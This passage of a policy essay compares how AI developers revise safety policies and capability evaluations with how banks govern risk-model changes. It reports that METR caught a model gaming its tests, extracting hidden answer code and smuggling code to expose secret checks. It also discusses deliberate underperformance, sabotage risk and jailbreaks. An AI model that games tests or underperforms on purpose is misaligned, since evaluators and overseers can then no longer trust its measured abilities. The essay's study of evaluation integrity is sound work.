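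In its list of the "most notable changes" in version 2.0, Anthropic's log omits at least one that loosened the policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that the 2023 policy let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as reckless development by a bad actor that threatened imminent global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened this exception so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

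Changes in either direction now follow the same process. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the oversight trust. This process would not correct a bias in how the executives choose which changes to propose.

### Version 2.2 and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's third level of safeguards, ASL-3, restricts what users can get from a model and protects its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Before May 2025, the theft protections explicitly excluded only one group of attackers, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

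Anthropic argued that a biological attack of the kind ASL-3 addresses becomes likely when many people have a model without safeguards, and that they would more likely get one through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards on almost any question) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so leaving those employees out hardly changed the risk. For the AI research threshold, Anthropic was worried about sabotage by the model itself, which requires no theft.

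This is a reasonable argument that theft by insiders is the less likely route, but a standard for preventing theft might still be expected to cover it. Even if few employees could steal the weights, one of them could post the weights online, where anyone could run the model without Anthropic's filters.

The timing alone proves little, because Anthropic released models on six dates in 2025, so a day picked at random had about a 13% chance of falling in the eight days before a release. The subject of the change is more telling, because it concerned the standard that Opus 4 was about to need. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, describes confusion inside the company about what that standard required. He writes that some colleagues believed ASL-3 required stopping even sophisticated technical staff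 with authorized access from stealing the weights, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard was lower, and Anthropic would probably have met that lower standard even without one of its main new security measures.

In version 2.2, Anthropic resolved the ambiguity by adopting the less strict reading. Under the stricter one, it would probably have had to delay the model or release it in breach of its own policy. This change too may have an innocent explanation, since a company is most likely to notice unclear wording when it first has to comply with it. Anthropic described the change as a "minor revision" of a footnote. No public record shows how hard the board questioned it.

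Anthropic leaned toward caution in deciding whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards at all. It applied them because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. According to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months later, after one large randomized trial. Anthropic explains that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, while the slower laboratory studies have unclear results and finish after more powerful models are available.

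Anthropic took similar care over the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore wrote a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

In these cases developers responded to an unclear result by adding protection, whereas JPMorgan accepted the lower figure without the evidence to support it. Cost may explain part of the difference. Anthropic found ASL-3 affordable, and a developer that can afford the safeguards loses little by assuming the worst, much like the well-capitalized banks that overstated their VaR. The next level of safeguards would have been far more expensive.

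### The end of the commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic removed that language in Version 3.0, nine months later and nineteen days after releasing Opus 4.6.

Security strong enough to stop states from stealing the weights also became only a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic removed the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work and the duty to make a full written case that it had dealt with the risks beyond that threshold. It also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, and Williams and Freund note that it gave no explanation. Existing protections stayed in place.

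According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to begin from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them, and now begins from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. The new policy retains two conditional promises to delay. If no competitor is close behind, Anthropic will hold back a model capable of automating AI research until it can make a strong case for safety. It will also delay such a model if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Karnofsky expects these promises to do little good or harm, because Anthropic can rarely know enough about its competitors to tell whether the conditions are met.

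Anthropic attributed the change to a combination of three causes. First, its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one did not persuade governments or rivals to act. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which found that defending model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

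Karnofsky defends the change, which he had pushed for since February 2025. He says that neither a new rise in risk nor new despair about regulation prompted it. He thinks the old policy had design flaws, the worst being its effect on risk assessment. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the next thresholds, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone, with great harm to itself and little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but he did not want to keep working under that pressure.

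He also doubts that a pause by one developer would have served as a warning. A developer may be unable to show that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous, and he expects rivals to treat a pause during that time as an opportunity. Fixed commitments can also misdirect effort. Anthropic, for example, may have put too much work into protecting model weights and too little into the unglamorous security measures that help against many threats. In his view, goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

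Karnofsky's account is the most direct testimony so far that AI developers face the pressure JPMorgan's reviewers faced. He was arguing for the change and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not neutral. But his admission that the company's risk assessors felt pushed toward findings of low risk is more credible because it is unflattering to his employer.

His remedy is more open to question. If JPMorgan had scrapped the limit, its traders would also have stopped pushing to change the VaR model, but the portfolio would have grown anyway. Removing the consequences of a measurement reduces the pressure to change it, but also makes the measurement less protective.

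Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's change to its pause commitment at first but came to support it on balance. They considered three options for the company. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exit it allowed, which would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its models added little extra risk. Or it could have dropped the commitment openly and offered something in return. They prefer the third option because they had never thought a pause likely.

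They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other developers will copy the retreat without adopting the new reports. Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of safety staff, or board approval before releasing a model above a certain level of ability.

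In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that other people had relied on. He credits the company with announcing the change before a crisis forced it to, and he does not argue that it should pause merely because it once said it would. His complaint is about trust. The old policy released Anthropic from its commitment if a rival crossed a threshold first, whereas under the new policy Anthropic is willing to cross it first. He concludes that the company should describe its intentions and stop using the word "commitment".

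Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy bound it to its commitments even if it later wanted to drop them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky replied that such claims probably contained some truth, but that he had seen surprisingly few details of who had promised what. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded in a reply quoted by Mowshowitz that staff had presented the early commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this deserved criticism.

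The two sides agree on more than the tone suggests. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and both Mowshowitz and Habryka accept that the old policy was unworkable. They differ over how hard it should be to change such a policy. Karnofsky wants people to judge a revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad. He writes that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but not hard to change policies in general. He would like revisions to meet somewhat less resistance than this one did.

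Even people who trust Anthropic have good reason for some presumption against loosening commitments. The company chooses which changes to propose and saves money when it drops a safeguard, and too little caution could do far more harm than too much. Karnofsky's point still limits how far the presumption should go, because developers learn to promise very little if critics punish every retreat equally.

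### A threshold crossed under the new rules

Events in November 2026 began to test Karnofsky's claim that honest reporting becomes easier when less depends on it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus, dated 10 November, in which Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that this particular model did not meet the threshold.

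The threshold comes from the highest research threshold in the old policy, one of those that Karnofsky says would have forced a pause. Anthropic had since narrowed the wording twice, but it still declared the threshold met, based on a forecast, before any single model had crossed it. This fits Karnofsky's prediction, as well as the theory that banks give supervisors more honest figures when capital requirements depend less on those figures.

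A company selling shares might also make such a declaration because it can face legal trouble for hiding a risk from investors, or because some investors may be pleased to hear that AI is speeding up its research. Neither motive has much to do with the safety policy, so a single declaration in a prospectus is modest evidence for Karnofsky's view.

On 30 November Anthropic went further than its policy required. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay to training. Version 3.1 of the policy had made explicit that the company could pause whenever it thought fit.

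The pause weakens both sides' earlier positions a little. Some people thought only a binding commitment could make Anthropic stop, but it stopped without one. Anthropic itself had argued that stopping alone would mostly help its rivals. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, so investors, at least on that day, did not treat the pause as a disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to slow down instead. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. A few days into the pause, it was too early to know whether it would meet that test.

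### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a provision in its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had broadened its own provision for responding to rivals six months earlier. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make the provision stricter than one that simply let OpenAI match its competitors, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

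The same revision removed persuasion from the risks for which OpenAI sets thresholds, with OpenAI reasoning that its product rules could address it. The revision also added several risks to study, including models that deliberately underperform in tests or undermine safeguards, but these have no thresholds that would delay a release. OpenAI published the revision one day before it released its o3 model. In 2026 it applied the framework strictly to Astra, restricting its own work before it knew whether the model had crossed the Critical threshold.

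Google DeepMind has mostly added risks to its Frontier Safety Framework. In February 2025 it added an approach to models that might deceive their developers, and in September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. The two categories are not identical, but they cover closely related dangers, and the developers made opposite changes in the same year. Evidence about the danger is therefore very unlikely to be the only reason for such changes.

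The February version also loosened Google DeepMind's commitments. Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic did much the same a year later. By the spring of 2025, all three developers had reserved some right to lower their safeguards, or not to adopt them, because of what others did.

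Anthropic nevertheless drew especially fierce criticism in 2026, because it had given up a promise that people remembered. One of Mowshowitz's readers complained that the safety community was punishing Anthropic more for breaking its promises than it punished OpenAI for caring less about safety. If that is right, outsiders react more to the direction of a change than to how much protection remains, and a developer that weakens strong commitments attracts more criticism than one whose commitments were weak from the start.

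### Outside criticism and its timing

Scrutiny is unequal here too, but in the opposite direction from JPMorgan, where the people with the energy to check a number wanted it lower. The loudest critics of AI developers want more safeguards. Thomas, who supported version 3.0, expected too little discussion of whether the new policy was any good. He could name three significant faults in it and expected to see none raised on X. Mowshowitz predicted that most of the attention would go to the removed commitment, and thought this reasonable because detailed criticism of new promises is less useful if the company can drop those too. Williams and Freund, however, did examine the new duties closely.

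However, outsiders usually scrutinize a change only after it has been decided. Anthropic does not have to publish a new version of its policy until the day it takes effect. Karnofsky collected private comments on drafts of version 3.0, and Thomas says a draft close to the final text had circulated widely among staff for at least three months, but the public saw the policy only after the board had approved it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly because it had dropped its commitment to pause. The statement appeared on 18 November 2026, almost nine months after the change.

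Criticism made after a version is published can still affect the next one. Readers' comments on version 3.0 led Anthropic to clarify the wording in version 3.1 within six weeks, though it considered neither of the two edits a significant change of substance. Version 3.2 then gave the oversight trust more influence over outside reviews. This partly addressed the complaint that the company was evaluating itself, though Anthropic did not attribute the change to its critics. None of the revisions up to July 2026 restored the commitment to pause.

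Criticism is unlikely to have been the only cause of the November pause, though it may have affected the timing or form. The pause came twelve days after the Center for AI Safety's statement, but Amodei had called for slower progress two months before the statement, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because he had come to believe that work on the risks could not keep up.

The expectation of criticism may matter more than the criticism itself. In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on how it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky writes that since then, people discussing a change to the filters have often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update, so the check comes before the decision. It now applies more widely, because Anthropic must report notable changes to its safeguards, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on changes to the policy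 itself.

The company has also set one rule that applies only to changes in one direction. It will try not to make its public safety goals less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them. Version 3.0 introduced this rule but might not have satisfied it, since the company wrote that version partly because the higher safeguards were out of reach. The goals have had some success so far. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months early, after comparing it with the results of its public bug bounties. Anthropic made that comparison itself, and meeting a goal early can also mean that the goal was too easy.

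Anthropic's biggest loosening of its policy got plenty of attention inside the company. Karnofsky describes a year of hard work and complains that changing the policy was too difficult. This is strong evidence that Anthropic doesn't approve every change that lowers reported risk without scrutiny. Smaller changes are harder to judge. A footnote about insiders or a narrower definition of "double the rate of progress" can decide whether a model meets the standard, but gives outsiders much less to react to than the end of a famous promise.

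## The record of AI developers: changes to evaluation methods

A developer can change which side of a threshold a model falls on by changing the test, even if the threshold stays the same. Many such changes are justified, because tests contain broken questions and leaked answers.

### Ways to move a score

Evaluators can change a model's score without changing the model. They can use different questions, a different grader, better elicitation or more attempts. They can also remove faulty tasks or replace the test with human judgement.

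The choice of questions can change a model's score even within one test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on a set the organizers do not publish.

Zeng and colleagues then wrote a new harness, the software around a model that determines what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. In their harness, the model writes down the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against what happens and uses it to plan. Sol's score on the public games rose to 95.4%, although the model was the same. Extra attempts contributed to the rise. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result,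 so the reruns could only raise the average.

Allowing a model more attempts can greatly raise its measured success rate. A model that succeeds at a task on 20% of tries will succeed at least once in ten tries 89% of the time, if the tries are independent. The higher figure applies when an attacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked and try again, rather than getting only one chance.

Removing tasks from a test can change scores slightly or greatly. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a coding test with 500 tasks. Epoch AI runs the 484 that it has validated on its own computers. A model that solves 400 of the 500 scores 80%. Without the 16 omitted tasks, it would score between 79.3% and 82.6%, depending on how many of them it had solved. When OpenAI cleaned up an earlier version of the test, one model's score doubled.

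Graders also make mistakes, whether they are people, AI models or automatic checks. The choice of grading model strongly affected the safety benchmark that Messing studied, so a new grader deserves as much attention as a new set of questions.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize, the organization behind ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The other, which ARC Prize adapted to OpenAI's models, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort:

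| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points in the standard harness but makes almost no difference in the adapted one. An evaluator who tested effort in only one harness would therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

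The gap remained in the next version of the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's November 2026 results for GPT-6.2 Astra. The model scored 100% in the adapted harness and 70.3% in the standard one, a difference of 29.7 points. That is about four times the 7.6 points by which it beat the old version's best score in the standard harness. In the adapted harness it improved by only 0.1 points, because the old version's score was already close to 100%.

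Constantin's (2026) title, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the gap to the harness. But the 62.7% also came from a harness, and a poor harness can hide abilities that the model has. ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the memory tools its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

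The same choice arises in tests that measure danger, although ARC-AGI-3 is not one of them. An attacker will use the best harness available, so a safety evaluation should normally rely on the higher score. Otherwise, a developer with a 75% threshold could truthfully report that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% and was below the threshold.

### Which direction is convenient

High scores help to sell models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score from the adapted harness. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI is also somewhat selective with its benchmark graphs, to make its models look good against rivals. A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation, by contrast, makes release easier.

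A developer's incentive to find a fault in a test therefore depends on what the test measures. Broken tasks lower scores, so a developer has a commercial reason to find them in a coding benchmark and to overlook them in a test of weapons knowledge. Leaked answers raise scores, so the incentives are reversed. Outsiders could check for this by comparing the harness, reasoning effort and number of attempts that a developer uses in product benchmarks and in safety tests. If the developer consistently put more effort into elicitation for its product benchmarks, that would be good evidence of unequal scrutiny.

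Developers don't always benefit from low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's launch announcement also lists Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, the test of software attacks, among the model's achievements. Companies that defend computer systems will pay for that ability, and OpenAI had already judged its safeguards sufficient for release, so the high score could no longer cause a delay. A developer's preference may switch from a low score to a high one once it has decided to release a model.

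### The history of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI has corrected one test, SWE-bench, that it used both to show customers how capable its models were and to help track whether they had reached the "Medium" level of autonomy in its Preparedness Framework. In the test, which dates from 2023, a model receives the description of a real software bug and the surrounding code, and has to write a fix. Hidden automatic checks determine whether the fix works and whether it has broken anything else.

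OpenAI found that many of the hidden checks rejected correct fixes. In one task, the description said only that the software ignored a certain setting, but the check required a warning message with exact wording that nobody could have guessed.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI cleaned up the test with its creators and 93 software developers, who reviewed 1,699 tasks. Three people reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded the 68.3% in which any of them found a serious problem. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks for the new test. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new test, up from 16% on the original in the same harness.

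The new test also contained fewer hard tasks, which could have explained the rise in scores. To check, OpenAI compared scores on tasks of similar difficulty and found that these had risen too. JPMorgan's reviewers never asked for this sort of explanation when VaR halved.

The clean-up probably also removed many usable tasks. If all the discarded tasks had been impossible, GPT-4o's score would have tripled to about 50%. It only doubled, which implies that GPT-4o had been solving about 8% of the discarded tasks, assuming the 500 chosen tasks were typical of those that passed the review. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict.

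The reviewers also looked mainly for faults that lowered scores. They graded each task on whether its description was too vague and whether its checks rejected valid fixes. They could report checks that accepted wrong fixes only in a box for other comments. A clean-up based on these reviews was likely to raise scores even if the test had contained as many faults that raised scores as faults that lowered them.

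This change raised the reported risk in the safety evaluation, and OpenAI made it openly, citing the danger of underestimating a model's abilities as one reason for the work. But the change also doubled a score that customers cared about, and under the framework of the time OpenAI could still release a model rated Medium. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how carefully OpenAI would look for an error that made a dangerous model look safe if correcting it would not help sales.

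In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, which affect the score in opposite directions.

First, many tasks were still broken. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Those made up 16% of the whole test. If all 82 were impossible, no model could honestly score more than 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

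The other reason is that models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for details of the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, a hidden check required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information from the software's later release notes.

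OpenAI audited failed tasks, which could only give it reasons to raise the score, and searched for memorized answers, which could only give it reasons to lower the score. It did not produce a corrected score because nobody knows how many tasks the models would have solved without having seen the answers.

OpenAI now recommends another test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of memorized answers. The switch makes it harder to compare models over time, since a lower score on the new test could mean a weaker model or harder tasks. Developers could avoid this problem by running a few successive models on both tests, as a bank runs two VaR models in parallel.

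### Checks on successes and failures

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports its main result as a time horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which is to estimate how long a human expert needs for each task and fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. The estimate will be too high if the model cheats, and too low if tasks are broken or the model deliberately does badly.

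METR looked for both cheating and deliberate failure when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating but suggested that the model was probably not holding back. METR drew further confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading, which depended on OpenAI's honesty.

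METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret checks. METR warned that Sol's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts.

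Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed without cheating, 20 succeed by cheating and 30 fail. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 50%. Leaving out the runs with cheating gives 62.5%, and counting them as successes gives 70%. None of these is obviously right, because a model that cheats may have been unable to solve the task, or may have taken an easier route to an answer it could have found without cheating. In a cybersecurity test, breaking into the grader is evidence of a dangerous skill, so counting it as a failure could make a capable model look safer than it is.

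Failed runs need checking too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes cases, documented by researchers in January 2026, in which AI agents followed instructions to aim for a stated score and still lost marks. An evaluator who examined only successful runs would miss this kind of fault.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update, describes how METR removed flawed tasks from its suite that month and added longer ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares results from the old and new suites. Since 2023, the time horizon of leading models had doubled every 165 days by the old estimate (about 4.6-fold growth a year) and every 131 days by the new one (about 6.9-fold). Measured from METR's earliest data, the doubling time hardly changed between the suites. The comparison combines the effects of removing faulty tasks and adding long ones. The difference is also less dramatic than it looks,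 because the new figure falls just inside the old estimate's uncertainty range of 129 to 211 days.

Errors in the human times can also shift the results. METR averages the times of people who completed a task and ignores those who tried and failed, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that including the failed attempts would raise models' time horizons by 28–47%, or seven to ten weeks of AI progress at the January doubling time. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people's times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress.

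The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in each of ErnestScribbler's variations, so this kind of error has fairly little effect on a forecast based on the trend. It would matter much more for a safety rule that applied above a fixed number of hours, because a reasonable change in method could move a model across that threshold.

### When a test becomes too easy

A test stops being useful for measuring progress when models solve nearly all of it. This happened quickly to METR's task suite. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. Metavert reports that METR later estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an uncertainty range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

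Harder tests are expensive and do not stay useful for long. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of writing the tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, making tasks four times as long keeps a test suite useful for only about seven more months.

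Anthropic reported in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. The company still published the scores, but based its decision mainly on a staff survey. None of the 16 participants thought that better tools could enable the model to replace a junior researcher within three months.

The survey is weak evidence on its own. Even if one in ten of Anthropic's staff had thought the model could do this, a random group of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time. The participants also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and outsiders cannot repeat the survey. The change of method lowered reported risk too, because the automated tests could no longer rule out the dangerous ability but the survey supported ruling it out.

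The survey's answer could still be right, because high benchmark scores can exaggerate what a model can do in a real job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six newer models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two models roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. People who work with a model every day may therefore notice weaknesses that an automated test misses.

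METR's November 2026 results also suggest that models are weaker at work that needs judgement. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, but that the models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of opinion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

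Capabilities have become harder to measure partly because some kinds of work are harder for a computer to check. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Whether a new research direction is promising is harder to check automatically, and the answer may take months to emerge. Automated AI research, one of the dangers developers most want to detect, involves both kinds of work, so evaluators have to choose between a precise score on part of the job and a less reliable opinion about all of it.

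Independent experts can also interpret the same evidence differently. METR had access to much of Anthropic's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

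### Waiting for outcomes

After each trading day, a bank learns whether its loss exceeded VaR. METR may not measure a new model until some time after its release, and it skips some models. Even when METR measures a model soon after release, the result is only another test result, whereas a trading loss is the outcome that VaR is supposed to predict. If a developer understates a dangerous ability, people may not notice until someone misuses the model.

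A year without a disaster is weak evidence that a developer's risk estimate is right. Suppose that a developer's tests imply one catastrophic misuse every 20 years, but the true rate is one every ten. The chance of a year without one is then about 90%, compared with the 95% implied by the tests, so such a year barely helps to tell the two rates apart. A year of daily backtests would probably expose an error of the same size in a bank's VaR.

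Better elicitation after release can partly substitute for backtesting. Zeng and colleagues raised Sol's score from 13% to 95%, which showed that earlier results had greatly understated what the model could do in those games. A higher score can prove that an earlier estimate was too low, but a failure to improve on the estimate does not prove that it was right. The method also works less well for the most dangerous abilities, because developers restrict access to them and responsible researchers may not publish what they find.

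### Published and unpublished changes

For three of the changes to tests since 2024, evaluators published both the old result and the new one:

| Change | Old result | New result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clean-up of SWE-bench, 2024 | GPT-4o solves 16% | GPT-4o solves 33.2% |
| METR's new task suite, January 2026 | Time horizon doubles every 165 days | Every 131 days |
| ARC Prize's adapted harness, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% |

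All three changes made AI look more capable, which counts against the idea that evaluators generally adjust their tests to report less risk. But they are not a fair sample, because two came from organizations that do not sell the models, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to welcome the third. OpenAI was also open about a correction in the other direction, when it replaced the possibly contaminated ExploitBench tasks.

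Developers can make many other changes without telling anyone. They can try several harnesses and report one, drop a task that seems faulty, or rewrite a grader's instructions. If a system card gives only the final score, outsiders cannot tell how many versions the developer tried or whether anyone asked why the result had fallen.

Outside evaluators see more than the public does, but they cannot always publish what they see. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary of the Sol evaluation. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping its competitors, which is a legitimate concern, and METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed.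 But readers cannot tell from the public record how thoroughly anyone checked unpublished changes, or whether changes that lowered a dangerous-capability score were checked less thoroughly than the others.

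## Rules in banking, nuclear power and accounting for changes that lower reported risk

AI developers mostly write their own rules for changing a safety test. Banks, nuclear plants and listed companies have followed outside rules for comparable changes for decades, and those rules differ on whether a change that lowers reported risk needs extra scrutiny. American bank regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ask for the same checks whether a change raises or lowers reported risk, but the European rule for credit models and an American rule for nuclear plants require more when reported risk falls.

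### American bank rules

In August 2012, American regulators published a new capital rule for trading risk. The rule required a bank to get its supervisor's written approval before using a model to calculate capital. The bank also had to promptly report any revision that would cause a "material change" in its risk-weighted assets, whether up or down. Validation had to be independent of the people who built and ran the model, or independent reviewers had to check the validation.

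These duties covered only models for calculating capital. JPMorgan had not submitted its January 2012 VaR model for approval because it planned to use the model only for other purposes. Senator Carl Levin, who led the Senate investigation, wrote in a 2013 letter to regulators, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (misdated 2012), that the OCC eventually decided the bank should have sought approval, because the model had nonstandard features and understated risk. He added that the OCC also found the bank was calculating capital with 40 VaR models that its own validators had rejected. In another case, he wrote, the bank used a model for several years while its validators waited for documents from the developers, and the validators never alerted senior management.

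The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC, known as SR 11-7, covered banks' models in general. Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Several provisions fit JPMorgan's case closely. A bank that adjusts a model should test the forecasts of both versions against actual outcomes, and reconsider if the new version does no better. It should also investigate gaps between a model and a benchmark. Anyone who calls a model's results conservative, as Hagan did, should define and measure that conservatism.

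None of these duties depends on whether a change raises or lowers reported risk. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that users rarely dispute results that favour them, and recommended seeking criticism from outside the business line. They did not ask validators to examine a change more closely because it lowered reported risk. The guidance was nine months old when JPMorgan's reviewers approved the new VaR model without comparing it with the old one. Following the guidance would probably have been enough, even though it treats changes in both directions alike. The reviewers might also have ignored a rule that required more scrutiny of changes that lower reported risk.

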